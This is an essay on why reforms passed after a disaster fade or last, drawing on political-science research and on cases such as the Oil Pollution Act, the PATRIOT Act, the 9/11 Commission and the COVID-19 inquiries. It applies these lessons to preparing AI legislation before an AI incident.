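# Making reforms last after a catastrophe: from COVID-19 to AI incidents

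## Why reforms made after a disaster fade

After a catastrophe, governments create laws, agencies, budgets and official duties to prevent the next one or limit its damage. The United States rewrote its law on oil spills after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989, and it created the Department of Homeland Security after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Some post-disaster reforms still work decades later, but others shrink or disappear once the public turns to other things, often without anyone voting to end them. Political scientists have studied how disasters suddenly make reform possible and how the reforms slowly decay afterward. Their findings are relevant to anyone writing law in response to COVID-19 or the AI incidents of 2026.

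### How a disaster opens the way for a law

The standard account comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, whose 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* divided policymaking into three streams. As Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes them, the problem stream is the recognition that something needs policymakers' attention, the policy stream is the set of proposals that analysts have worked out, and the politics stream includes elections, lobbying and shifts in the public mood. The streams stay separate for long periods. Everyone may know about a problem that has no workable remedy, or a good proposal may go unused because nobody in power wants it. When the three streams meet, a policy window opens, a limited period in which reform is possible.

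Kingdon thought that most problems need "a little push" to get noticed, and used the term focusing event for a crisis or disaster that provides it. Thomas Birkland, a political scientist who specializes in disaster policy, tightened this loose definition in 1997, and *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) sets out his version. A focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It does harm, or reveals that harm could come, and the harm falls on a definable place or community. Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time. Birkland speaks of *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand which ones will change the agenda.

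Birkland's *After Disaster* credits public outrage at the visible damage from the Exxon Valdez oil spill with ending a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress, which passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania led to much less change. Its effects were intangible, and the politics of nuclear power were already polarized.

A disaster can reach the political agenda without governments learning from it. Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* names four conditions for an event to change policy: media attention, salience for a large part of the public, advocacy groups, and policy ideas that existed before the event. Natural hazards in the United States often lack the advocacy groups, a situation Birkland describes with another scholar's phrase, "policy without publics". Engineers and emergency managers want more mitigation, meaning work done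 in advance to reduce damage, such as stricter building codes or keeping houses off floodplains, but few voters organize around it.

Press attention to a hazard can be brief. In the same book, Birkland sorted *New York Times* stories from January 1990 to October 2002. Of 376 stories about hurricanes, only 13 appeared when no particular hurricane was in the news. By contrast, 210 of 345 earthquake stories appeared between earthquakes, and many of those discussed the risk of a bigger one. Mitigation came up in 4 percent of the stories published while a hurricane was in the news, compared with 16 percent for earthquakes.

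A new law is weak evidence that anyone learned anything. DeLeo and colleagues point out that many post-disaster laws simply put more money into existing programmes without asking whether those programmes work. They looked at the eleven COVID-19 laws that Congress enacted between March and the third quarter of 2020, including an economic package of about $2 trillion. The laws paid for relief, testing and care, or loosened the rules of existing programmes, and none sought to change institutions so as to prevent a similar crisis. The count stops in the middle of the emergency, so it can't settle what Congress did later. But it does show where the window's first and widest months went. (They also doubt that COVID-19 was a focusing event in Birkland's sense at all, since it built up over weeks, spread across the world, and was known to officials before the public took notice.)

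Governments can also learn the wrong lesson from a disaster. Birkland, in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* (2009), argues that the emergency response on September 11 was reasonably good in New York and at the Pentagon, and that the failures were in areas such as intelligence and immigration control. Congress nevertheless moved the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which handles floods and hurricanes, into the new Department of Homeland Security. Official inquiries do not reliably correct such mistakes. A policy brief from the Scholars Strategy Network concludes that "lessons learned" reports seldom produce real learning, because agencies often write them quickly, under pressure to be seen doing something.

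### Why attention and money fall

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described what he called the issue-attention cycle. It has five stages:

1. The pre-problem state, in which the problem exists but the public has not taken it up.
2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm, when people suddenly notice and believe that it can be solved.
3. Sobering up, as people learn how much a real improvement would cost.
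4. Fading attention, as the public slowly turns away.
5. The post-problem state, in which other issues have taken over.

*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) tested the idea against the record of US government organizations and found that organizational activity peaked during or just after the period of greatest public concern. This timing is awkward for reformers because a new agency is designed when enthusiasm is highest but has to do nearly all of its work while interest is falling.

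Some changes can last even if public attention follows Downs's cycle. According to DeLeo and colleagues, Birkland holds that an event can leave lasting institutions behind after the alarm passes, and they give the Oil Pollution Act as one example. The alarm may also be getting weaker. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* (2026) compared Google searches for eighteen hurricanes, six each from before, during and after the pandemic, and found significantly less interest in the later two groups. The study attributes the decline partly to misinformation and polarization, but search counts alone cannot establish the cause.

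A disaster can also make prevention harder to fund, even as it strengthens the case for it. *Defocusing Disasters?* (Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet, 2026) presents a model of climate policy in which each disaster raises the perceived value of prevention but also destroys output and forces spending on reconstruction. Prevention then competes with rebuilding for a smaller budget. This is theory rather than measurement, but finance ministries would recognize the trade-off.

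The best-known evidence on why politicians neglect prevention comes from *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009). Healy and Malhotra tested whether the president's party gained votes where Washington had spent more on relief (payments after a disaster) or on preparedness (work done beforehand, such as flood control, training and planning). They used data on disaster damage, federal spending and votes from the country's 3,141 counties, covering the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Their regressions compare each county with itself at other elections and control for anything that affected the whole country in a given year.

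Relief spending won votes for the president's party. An increase from $1 to $10 per person in a county was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points, or one additional vote for roughly every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes, even when projects began and finished within one presidential term, which would have made it easy for the president to claim credit.

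Yet preparedness spending saved more than it cost. A 1 percent increase in one election cycle, about $6.7 million, was associated with about $49.4 million less damage in the next, or $7.37 saved per dollar. Healy and Malhotra estimate that the savings rise to about $15 per dollar when later years are counted, assuming a 4 percent interest rate and 6 percent annual depreciation. That is an average over past projects, and they concede that the next project would probably return less. A 2005 study by the Multihazard Mitigation Council, which Birkland cites, put the return on mitigation at four dollars per dollar. Either figure would justify spending much more than the government did. From 1985 to 2004, it spent an average of $195 million a year on preparedness and $3.05 billion on relief.

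When Healy and Malhotra separated payments to individuals, such as compensation to farmers for lost crops, from collective relief, such as clearing debris, only the payments to individuals won votes. So voters may be distinguishing between private and shared benefits as much as between relief and prevention. The data include too little preparedness money paid to individuals to show whether voters would reward it, and the imprecise estimate is consistent with both a sizeable reward and none. The study is also observational. Relief goes disproportionately to counties that already favour the president's party, and although the regressions control for the previous vote, they provide weaker evidence of cause and effect than an experiment would.

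### Legal form and money

How easily a reform fades depends partly on the form it takes. A statute is a law passed by the legislature. In the United States, only another statute can repeal it, though a court can strike it down. A president can issue an executive order, which is an instruction to the executive branch, without a vote in Congress, and the next president can cancel it just as quickly. A voluntary pledge, such as a company's promise to test its products, usually has no legal force, so whoever made it can stop keeping it.

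FEMA created Project Impact in 1997, under its director James Lee Witt, to build partnerships between local governments and businesses for reducing disaster damage. When an earthquake struck near Olympia, Washington, in 2001, supporters credited the programme with the relatively light damage in Seattle. The Bush administration ended it that year, and members of Congress tried and failed to restore $25 million for it. Birkland thinks the programme was easy to end because it was Witt's own initiative, not a mandate from Congress, and because few local supporters defended it. It was also too new to have firm evidence of its effects.

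A statute, however, does not guarantee money. The US Congress normally passes one law, called an authorization, to create a programme or power and permit funding for it, and another, called an appropriation, to provide the money, usually for one year. In 1956 Congress passed a Federal Flood Insurance Act, but the House then refused to fund it and the programme never started. Congress did not enact the scheme that exists today until 1968.

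Mandatory funding avoids the yearly vote because a standing law provides the money until Congress changes that law, as with Social Security pensions. This is a large advantage for a programme whose benefits nobody sees in a quiet year. With yearly appropriations, its supporters have to win every year, and a single loss can interrupt the work.

### Five ways a reform dies

Haselswerdt (2014), in *The Lifespan of a Tax Break*, observes that what happens after the president signs a bill determines the shape of policy as much as what happened before. Once enacted, a reform can die in five ways:

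1. Repeal: lawmakers formally end the measure. Congress repealed section 409 of the Stafford Act, the main US disaster law, which had required states to write a mitigation plan before receiving certain grants, and put a new planning rule in its place.
2. Lapse: a time limit runs out and nobody renews the measure, as happened in 2023 to parts of the main US pandemic-preparedness law.
3. Loss of money: the law stands but the funds shrink or stop. Congress cut appropriations for disaster mitigation in the years after the Disaster Mitigation Act of 2000 had expanded it.
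4. Loss of staff or leadership: the agency keeps its name but not the people or functions it needs. FEMA lost its preparedness work to another part of Homeland Security, under leaders who, in Birkland's judgement, did not understand the value of mitigation.
5. Non-enforcement: the duty remains in law and nobody makes it bite. Before its repeal, section 409 often produced plans that states wrote as a formality, while the grants went to projects that bore little resemblance to them.

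Lawmakers have to go on record against a reform only when they repeal it. A reform can lapse if they do nothing, and it can fail in the other ways through budget lines, appointments and enforcement decisions that few people outside the field follow. A reform can also fail in more than one way at once. Section 409 had stopped having much effect long before Congress removed it, so anyone who tracked only the statutes would have dated its failure years too late.

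Some of this damage can be undone, though in this case only after a second catastrophe. Congress returned the preparedness functions to FEMA in the Post-Katrina Reform Act of 2006, after Hurricane Katrina had overwhelmed the federal, state and local response in 2005.

### How often programmes survive

US federal programmes are often restructured or ended, despite a saying in Washington that they are immortal. Berry, Burden and Howell (2010), in *After Enactment*, found this in the histories of the federal domestic programmes established between 1971 and 2003, using a dataset that separates the two outcomes. Appropriations also changed significantly over a programme's life. The main predictor they propose is partisan turnover, because the majority in the enacting Congress wanted the programme and later Congresses only inherit it. The more the party make-up of a sitting Congress differs from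 that of the enacting one, the more likely it is to transform, cut or end the programme, and the histories supported this prediction.

Eric Patashnik, a political scientist who studies reforms after their passage, summarised the same research in an interview with the Niskanen Center. He said a programme has a 4 to 5 percent chance of "mutating or dying" in each of its first ten years. Compounded over the decade, that is between a third and two fifths of all programmes. The figure overstates outright failure, since a restructured programme may be better than the original. It also covers domestic programmes in general, and nobody has published a comparable rate for reforms passed after disasters. Those reforms could be more durable because of the shock behind them, or less durable because they were passed in haste.

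Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) examines why some reforms outlast others, using case studies that include tax reform, farm subsidies, airline deregulation, emissions trading and government procurement. Patashnik deliberately chose hard cases. Kelman (2008), in *How to sustain reforms*, notes that these reforms were made for the general public, without powerful interest groups behind them and often against the incentives of elected officials. Reforms are also hard to sustain because they take time to work. Kamarck, who ran the Clinton administration's programme to overhaul government, remarks in *Reinventing Reform*, a review of Patashnik's book, that leaders are often out of power by the time a reform produces results.

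Patashnik argues that reforms last when they destroy the existing policy subsystem, the settled circle of officials, legislators and interest groups that ran the field, and rearrange the politics around it. Airline deregulation did this. Congress abolished the board that had set fares and routes, and airlines then built their businesses around open competition, which left no agency to restore the old rules and gave many firms a reason to resist their return. A handful of chosen cases can't prove a general law, and none of the reforms named here followed a disaster, but the mechanism fits the evidence on prevention well. Hazard planning seldom creates firms or voters who would lose something visible if it stopped, so a disaster reform that leaves the old circle in place has to rely on public attention, which fades.

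## Writing the law before the disaster happens

Writing a major bill from scratch can take longer than public attention lasts, so lawmakers in a hurry use text that already exists. *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, an essay for AI policy advocates, gives recent examples. After the 2008 financial collapse, Congress approved the bank rescue known as TARP within days, basing it largely on a three-page proposal the Treasury had drafted months earlier. In 2020 a federal commission published more than 80 recommendations on cybersecurity. Nine months later the public learned of the SolarWinds hack, and Congress drew heavily on those recommendations for a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents.

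The essay concludes that existing proposals determine the content of crisis legislation "almost entirely". This is too strong, because its examples are all successes and omit drafts that were ready when a disaster happened but were never adopted. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) claims more cautiously that crises frequently produce some kind of governance, and that its quality depends heavily on prior preparation.

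A proposal needs five things before it counts as ready:

- Statutory text, meaning the exact wording of the law. A list of principles still leaves weeks or months of drafting.
- A cost estimate that shows who would pay.
- A sponsor, a legislator who will introduce the bill and defend it.
- A committee route: which committees have authority over the subject, and what their chairs would accept.
- An agreed account of the cause, so that supporters don't spend the window arguing about what went wrong.

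### The Oil Pollution Act: fourteen years of drafts

In July 1975 the Attorney General sent Congress a study and a draft bill for a single national system to compensate the victims of oil spills. Walter Jones, a North Carolina Democrat who chaired the House Merchant Marine and Fisheries Committee from 1981, recounts what happened next in *Oil Spill Compensation and Liability Legislation* (1989). The committee approved a bill in every Congress after the study arrived, and the full House passed a bill in five of those Congresses.

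Large spills kept happening while these drafts were available. The tanker Argo Merchant ran aground off Nantucket in December 1976, and the House passed a bill the following September by 322 to 59. The Senate passed a different version in October 1978, ten days before the session ended, too late to reconcile the two. Starting in 1979, the Ixtoc I well in the Gulf of Mexico leaked at least 125 million gallons of oil over nine months, more than ten times what the Exxon Valdez would spill. The House passed a bill again, by 288 to 11, and supporters attached it to the hazardous-waste bill that became Superfund. Negotiators dropped the oil provisions in return for Senate leaders' promise to move them quickly in the next Congress. Those leaders then lost their majority, and the Reagan administration opposed the bill until 1984.

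The main obstacle was preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. The early House bills would have replaced state liability rules and compensation funds with one federal system, and the Senate refused to take away the states' right to set stricter rules. Jones's committee made concessions on the funds in 1986 but still insisted on federal liability rules. That year Congress enacted a small tax on oil to pay for a federal spill fund, but the tax would take effect only if Congress passed the rest of the scheme.

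Jones introduced the next version, H.R. 1465, on March 16, 1989, according to a timeline from NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency. Eight days later, the Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Alaska. In June, Jones's committee still voted 26 to 16 to override state liability laws. The full House reversed this in November by a vote of 279 to 143. The Los Angeles Times' *House Votes to Let States Enact Strict Oil Spill Laws* partly attributed the result to the spill, which appeared to have weakened the oil industry's influence.

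Negotiations between the two chambers then stalled. In June 1990, *Watching Washington Fresh Spills May Prod Lawmakers* (Crow, 1990) reported that new tanker accidents off New York and Galveston might restart the talks. Both chambers passed the final text unanimously in early August, and President George H.W. Bush signed it on August 18, almost seventeen months after the spill.

Even after fourteen years of drafting, Congress did not pass the law quickly. Mulkern (2010), in *How Long to Pass an Oil Spill Bill?*, interviewed people who had worked on it. Duncan Smith, the committee's Republican counsel, said Congress took that long partly because 1989 was not an election year, so no adjournment was forcing a vote. Scott Segal, a lawyer for barge operators, said members felt it was "better to get it right than get out fast".

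The extra time seems to have improved the law. The earlier bills were mostly about who pays after a spill. During the final negotiations, legislators also decided to require double hulls on most oil tankers and barges, as the Oil & Gas Journal's *Conferees agree on oil spill liability measure for US* reported. This preventive measure came more from the disaster than from the earlier bills.

However, the Act still capped liability for damages at $75 million, the figure Jones's committee had proposed for offshore facilities in 1981 and again in 1987. The cap was still in force in 2010, when BP's Deepwater Horizon blowout caused many times that amount in damage. Jerry Taylor of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Mulkern that smaller operators had lobbied for a cap and that Bush had threatened a veto without one. Although the cap was not just an oversight, anyone who reuses an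 old draft should check every dollar figure in it.

### The PATRIOT Act: forty-five days

The USA PATRIOT Act expanded the government's powers to conduct surveillance and share the results. *The making of the USA PATRIOT ACT I* (Wong, 2005) traces much of the Act to earlier proposals. Viet Dinh, the Justice Department official in charge of drafting, asked prosecutors and investigators around the country for ideas and compiled about fifty, most of them already familiar in some form. Some came from antiterrorism legislation of 1996, including roving wiretaps, which follow a person from phone to phone. Wong severely criticizes how the Act was made, but his account undercuts the charge that the Justice Department invented everything in the panic.

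Wong's account and a speech by Patrick Leahy, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, in the Congressional Record's *USA PATRIOT Act of 2001* (2001) give the sequence:

- September 13: the Senate attaches a first set of antiterrorism measures to a spending bill, after about thirty minutes of debate. Nearly half of them had passed the Senate a year and a half before.
- September 19: Attorney General John Ashcroft gives Congress the administration's proposal.
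- September 25: Ashcroft appears before Leahy's committee for an hour and three-quarters. Some members never get to ask a question.
- October 11 and 12: the Senate passes its bill by 96 to 1, and the House passes a similar one the next day.
- October 24 and 25: the House and then the Senate pass a final version, without a formal conference to reconcile the two bills.
- October 26: President George W. Bush signs it.

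Congress could move this quickly because it had existing text to work from, but it also skipped most of the usual review. Senate leaders never sent the bill to committee for amendment. The House Judiciary Committee negotiated its own version and approved it unanimously, as the radio programme On the Media recounts, but House leaders replaced that version before the vote on October 12. Jerrold Nadler, a New York Democrat, complained on the floor that members had had no chance to read the 187-page bill.

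There was disagreement about how much Congress had changed Ashcroft's proposal. The Association of College & Research Libraries' *Washington Hotline* called the result "only modestly changed", while Leahy listed ten improvements, including measures against money laundering, more help for victims and further checks on the new powers. These descriptions could both be fair, since most of the ten were additions and could have left the core surveillance powers largely as they were. Congress put expiry dates on some of those powers. Leahy also expected some provisions to face difficult tests in court.

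Some of these proposals were available because Congress had already rejected them. In 1995 the Senate voted down an amendment that would have extended emergency wiretaps to terrorism cases, and Senator John Ashcroft voted against it. An attack is a legitimate reason to reconsider such proposals. But nobody writing in the 1990s could have known how the September 11 plot would work, and Congress passed the Act before any official inquiry had reported on why the government missed it. The proposals were ready, or nearly ready, in four of the five senses above, but they did not rest on a tested account of the cause.

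Congress worked from old text in both cases, but it took seventeen months to pass one law and six weeks to pass the other. Much of the difference came from fear of another attack and from leaders who were willing to bypass their own committees. Drafters can't control either factor. It is safer to assume that the text may one day pass almost unread, so hearings and debates with opponents should happen while nobody is in a hurry.

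### Whether to plan around AI warning shots

In AI policy, a warning shot is a smaller disaster or near miss that shows the danger of a larger one while there is still time to act. People who worry about advanced AI disagree about how much to plan around warning shots.

Wilkinson and colleagues think that rivalry between the United States and China makes binding international rules close to impossible in normal times, but that a crisis could briefly change this. In a report for Chatham House, a London policy institute, they recommend drafting treaty text now so that governments have it ready when a crisis comes. They would settle its scope and main obligations in advance, keep other parts modular so that negotiators can fit them to the crisis, and make the text enforceable by existing bodies. Their model is a draft amendment on hydrofluorocarbons, a family of refrigerant gases, that was ready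 years before governments agreed to the Kigali Amendment in 2016.

*The Pre-Positioning Problem* applies similar reasoning to Congress. It recommends keeping proposals short enough to anchor a negotiation and showing them to the relevant staff before the crisis. It also recommends that advocates circulate their explanation of the problem early. If the public first hears an accident blamed on one company's faulty product, Congress will probably write a law about faulty products. The AI industry is already well placed to supply its own explanation, with more than 3,500 registered federal lobbyists working on AI.

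Some AI safety campaigners say it is a myth that we can rely on warning shots. A serious AI failure might first look like a string of unrelated equipment faults, and the public might lose interest before investigators found the cause. The companies with the best evidence would have reasons to play it down. People might also get used to frequent minor incidents, and a large disaster might come without a smaller one first. The campaigners also think it is callous to hope for a disaster. They would rather persuade the public now, because people can only recognise a warning if they already understand the danger.

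This is a good argument against waiting for a warning shot, but a weaker one against drafting a bill in advance. A bill takes little effort to draft and would be useful if a warning shot came, so drafting one makes sense even for people who neither expect nor hope for that. Events in 2026 also suggest that a warning need not involve mass harm. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) describes how the Trump administration reacted after Anthropic announced Mythos, an AI model with strong hacking abilities, in April. Officials first showed interest in tighter controls. In early June the White House settled on a voluntary scheme for companies to share models with the government before release. Less than two weeks later it banned access to Mythos worldwide, and at the end of June it lifted the ban. The model's abilities were enough to get the government's attention, but officials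 had no settled procedure for responding.

Leicht and Phillips-Robins conclude instead that the state should build its capacity before the next shock. Software companies could use a few weeks' private access to Mythos to find and fix their own flaws. Vaccines and stockpiles of protective equipment take far longer to prepare, so a law passed after an AI-assisted biological attack would come too late for that attack, however well drafted. A government without its own evaluators may also see no option between a crackdown and doing nothing, or may leave the decision to intelligence agencies that work in secret.

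Winter and Bullock offer the fullest version of this position in *Radical Optionality*. They argue that governments should prepare to regulate AI without yet regulating heavily, because it is deeply uncertain when transformative AI will arrive and how best to govern it, and because competent institutions take a long time to build. Their proposed measures include reporting requirements, protection for whistleblowers, channels for sharing information with allies, testing before release and better security for model weights (the files that contain a trained model). They say the burden on companies would be negligible and that taxpayers would bear the cost. But the burden on companies probably wouldn't be negligible if testing became mandatory, an option they leave open.

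The best reply is that capacity needs money and legal authority, which governments seldom provide in quiet times. Healy and Malhotra's finding that voters did not reward preparedness spending applies here too. Capacity can also disappear. *The Pre-Positioning Problem* notes that the government narrowed the mission of the US AI Safety Institute and dissolved a cyber incident review board in the middle of an investigation. Leicht and Phillips-Robins accept that Congress will eventually have to supply funds and hiring powers, but they thought a major AI bill was unlikely in 2026 and would start with what executive agencies can already do.

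The positions conflict less than their advocates suggest. The case for building capacity first is very strong when a defence takes years to develop, because the work has to start before any warning. A bill drafted in advance can save critical months when a legal power or duty is missing. It would make sense for the first such bill to fund the evaluators and give them access to models, since most later rules would depend on their work.

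### Keeping a draft ready

| Part of the draft | What to have in hand | Signs that it is going stale |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Full wording, with optional parts that lawmakers can remove without breaking the rest | Congress has changed the laws it would amend |
| Technical terms | A stable purpose in the statute, and details that an agency can update | New models of concern fall outside the terms, or harmless products fall inside |
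| Money | A yearly cost, a source of funds and a reason for every dollar figure | Salaries, testing costs or likely damages have outgrown the estimate |
| Sponsors | Members of both parties in both chambers, with briefed staff | A sponsor has retired or lost a committee chair |
| Committee route | Each committee's claim to the subject, and its known objections | A chair has changed, or another committee has taken an interest |
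| Cause | A short account of the failures the bill would prevent, and of those it would not | Recent incidents happened in some other way |
| Review | Written criticism from agencies, companies and civil liberties groups, with answers | The last round came before the current generation of models |

When a bill is written before a disaster, its sponsors can be the first thing it loses. Of the sixteen House members who introduced the original oil spill bill, six were still in Congress in 1989, and only three of those were still leading the effort.

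Jones's committee revised its bill about every two years, because unfinished bills die at the end of each Congress. The proposed liability limit for tankers rose from $30 million in 1976 to $60 million in 1985. That pace suited oil tankers but would be too slow for AI, where the White House changed its approach to a single model several times in one spring.

No study seems to have tested how often a shelved bill needs revising, so any schedule is a matter of judgement. It would be reasonable to check the technical terms and the account of the cause every three months, and again after any serious incident or major model release. The cost estimate and list of sponsors could be reviewed yearly, and the whole bill redrafted for each new Congress. Winter and Bullock prefer definitions that officials can update faster than a statute, which would keep most of the quarterly changes out of the main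 text. If the core of the bill still needs changing at every quarterly check, it is probably tied too closely to the models that existed when it was drafted.

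## Getting both parties to own the reform

A bill that is ready in time may still pass with only one party's votes. The other party will eventually take power, and Berry and colleagues found that this kind of turnover endangers programmes. When everyone associates a law with one party, the other can easily cut it to save money, and has sometimes promised voters that it would.

A new government may be able to stop a reform without repealing it. Britain's Labour government included a "socio-economic duty" in the Equality Act 2010 that would require public bodies to consider how their major decisions affect inequality. Labour lost office a month later, and the Conservative-led governments that followed never brought the duty into force in England.

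Laws passed by one party sometimes survive. The Affordable Care Act, which extended health insurance, passed Congress in 2010 without a Republican vote, and Republicans spent years trying to repeal it. They failed in the Senate by a single vote in 2017, when millions of people stood to lose insurance. Preparedness programmes have no such beneficiaries, so they have a greater need for support from both parties. It is hard to measure how much that support helps, because reforms that both parties back were often less contentious from the start.

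A commission is one way to get both parties to own a reform. Congress sets up a temporary panel to investigate and recommend changes, and the leaders of both parties usually choose its members. If the panel agrees, each party has respected figures who signed the findings and can defend them to sceptical colleagues.

### Designing the commission

The Congressional Research Service's *Proposals for a COVID-19 Congressional Advisory Commission in the 117th Congress* (2021) compares six bills to create a commission on the pandemic. Four of them have much the same structure as the commission that investigated September 11. The president would appoint the chair, and a congressional leader of the opposing party would appoint the vice chair. Party leaders in the two chambers would choose the other eight members in equal numbers, so each party would appoint five of the ten.

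The Congressional Research Service warns that a commission split evenly between the parties can deadlock, since neither side can outvote the other. But if one party chooses more of the members, the other may not support the findings. Democratic leaders chose six of the ten members of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created in 2009, and Republican leaders chose four. A commentary from the Hoover Institution described the commission as "essentially disintegrating" in the month its report was due. It finally reported in January 2011 on a six-to-four party-line vote.

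Few congressional commissions can issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents. The Congressional Research Service counted 161 congressional commissions created between 1989 and 2020, and only 12 had that power. The four COVID-19 bills would have allowed a subpoena if the chair and vice chair agreed or if enough members voted for it, which in two of the bills meant six. With five members from each party, both routes would have required some support from each side, so a united party could have blocked a subpoena.

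Deadlines are harder to choose, because a short one may leave too little time to hire staff and investigate, while a long one may mean that the report arrives after the decisions have been made. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the financial crisis, six months before the commission on the crisis reported. The 9/11 Commission had 18 months, later extended by 60 days, and its statute allowed only 18 days for appointing the members. An inquiry into an AI incident would probably need to issue an early interim report, because the model involved could be obsolete before the full report was ready.

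The 9/11 Commission hired a single staff of about eighty instead of letting each party bring its own. This made it easier to write a common account of the facts, but it also concentrated influence in the executive director, the historian Philip Zelikow. Some victims' families objected to him because he had worked on the Bush administration's transition. To avoid similar disputes over commissioners, two of the COVID-19 bills excluded anyone involved in the federal pandemic response.

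Commissions normally close soon after they report, just when someone needs to press for action. Congress can promise in advance to vote on the recommendations under fast-track rules, which let a simple majority in the Senate force a final vote. Two of the six bills included such a promise, but their commissions would have looked for regulations to cut or simplify. None of the four bills for a real investigation of the pandemic guaranteed a vote.

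### What the 9/11 Commission achieved

President George W. Bush at first resisted an independent inquiry into the September 11 attacks. The victims' families campaigned for one, and in November 2002 he signed a law creating it. Thomas Kean, a former Republican governor of New Jersey, became chair, and Lee Hamilton, a former Democratic congressman from Indiana, became vice chair.

All ten members signed the report, which came out in July 2004, during a presidential election campaign. The most prominent of its 41 recommendations were to appoint a single director for the country's intelligence agencies and to create a national counterterrorism centre, because the agencies had failed to share what they knew before the attacks.

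Commissioners and families lobbied for the proposals through the autumn. In November House Republican leaders held back a compromise bill after two of their committee chairs objected, one of whom feared that the Pentagon would lose control of intelligence that troops relied on. Congress passed a revised version in December by 336 to 75 in the House and 89 to 2 in the Senate. Bush signed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act on December 17, less than five months after the report.

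By 2025 the post of director of national intelligence had survived four changes of party in the White House. But both parties' ownership of the reform did not protect the office's staff. That August the director, Tulsi Gabbard, announced plans to cut the office's workforce by more than 40 percent.

When their official mandate ended, the commissioners also raised private money to follow up on their recommendations as the 9/11 Public Discourse Project. In December 2005 they published a report card with one A-minus, twelve Ds and five Fs. In 2007, after Democrats had won control of both chambers, Congress passed a second law to implement more of the recommendations. The report card kept attention on the unfinished recommendations, but the election probably did more to get the law passed.

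Congress did much less to reform its own oversight of security and intelligence, which the commission had called one of its most difficult and important proposals. Leaders of the Department of Homeland Security were appearing before 88 committees and subcommittees, and the commission wanted one main committee for the department in each chamber. For intelligence, it wanted either a joint committee or a stronger committee in each chamber, with control over funding. Both chambers did create homeland security committees, but other committees kept large parts of the subject, and later counts put the number of bodies overseeing the department above 100. The report card gave intelligence oversight a D. Legislators would have had to vote to give up some of their own power, which they had not had to do when they reorganized the intelligence agencies and took power from officials.

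### COVID-19: one country without a commission and one with an inquiry

The United States never held an equivalent inquiry into COVID-19. The closest attempt was a panel proposed in the PREVENT Pandemics Act, a bill by Democratic senator Patty Murray and Republican senator Richard Burr. According to the Congressional Record, Murray told the Senate that the committee had approved the bill by 20 votes to 2. The Hill's *Spending bill would revamp pandemic response, Medicaid funding* reported that in December 2022 congressional leaders put most of the bill into a $1.7 trillion spending package but dropped the panel.

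Democrats held the White House and both chambers at the time, so Republican opposition alone does not explain the lack of a COVID commission. UnHerd (2023) quotes a New York Times report that the White House was "privately resisting" a commission and that Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, had not brought the legislation to a vote. The economist Carl Schramm, in The Hill's *In lieu of a COVID Commission, a new report exposes CDC failures* (2022), guessed that President Biden feared the damage a credible report could do to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Bloomberg Government's *Push for 9/11-Style Pandemic Commission Boosted by Survivors* also recorded a view in Congress that investigating was legislators' own job.

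Bush had also resisted a commission after 9/11, and bereaved families campaigned for one after both 9/11 and COVID-19. One plausible difference is that presidents of both parties, and governors in every state, had managed the pandemic, so each party could expect a report to criticize some of its own officials.

Schramm belonged to a group, led by Zelikow and funded by four foundations, that had been preparing for the official inquiry since early 2021. By the time PBS reported on it, the group had identified more than 40 lines of inquiry. Zelikow explained in TIME (2023) that its 34 experts, who became the Covid Crisis Group, had interviewed nearly 300 people and thought a national commission was inevitable. When none came, they published *Lessons from the COVID War* in April 2023. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the COVID War* (2023), they complain that the pandemic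 had left both parties' agendas "mostly undisturbed". The group had expertise and a tested leader, but it could not compel evidence, and no party leader had appointed its members or was obliged to respond to them.

The House did investigate, through a select subcommittee that Republicans controlled from January 2023, but the findings, whatever their merits, reached the public as one party's case. The parties did occasionally agree. CNN's *House's Covid committee investigation struggles to overcome polarizing politics* reported that members of both wanted to look further into how New York had counted deaths under Governor Andrew Cuomo. But the majority's final report, issued in December 2024, ran to more than 500 pages and concluded that the virus had most likely escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, and the Democratic members issued their own report. Four months later the Trump White House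 replaced the government's COVID-19 information site with a page on the laboratory theory that drew on the majority's findings.

No politicians sit on the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. Boris Johnson's Conservative government set it up in June 2022 under the Inquiries Act 2005, which lets it compel evidence. It has a single chair, the retired judge Heather Hallett, and divides its work into ten modules. The first report appeared in July 2024, two weeks after Labour won a general election, so the ministers who had to respond to it had not been in government during the pandemic.

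Ministers still resisted the recommendations that would have constrained them. Hallett's "most important" proposal was an independent statutory body to advise on emergency preparedness. Markson (2025), in *Ministers sidestep 'most important' recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*, found that the government accepted the need for independent advice without agreeing to create the body. The government also promised a national pandemic exercise that year but would not commit to one every three years.

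The UK Government (2026) said in March that it "broadly agrees" with the recommendations of the second report, on political decision-making. It declined to make assessments of children's rights a legal requirement, arguing that they could become mechanical. It agreed to bring the socio-economic duty of 2010 into force, but Labour had created that duty and promised in its 2024 manifesto to revive it. A government may prefer the recommendations it already supported, even when the inquiry that makes them is independent.

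An inquiry's independence does not keep party politics out of the response either. When New Zealand's government accepted all 63 recommendations of its COVID-19 inquiry in some form, 21 of them in full, the health minister used the occasion to attack "the previous Labour Government's mistakes" (New Zealand Government, *Government responds to COVID-19 Inquiry*, 2026).

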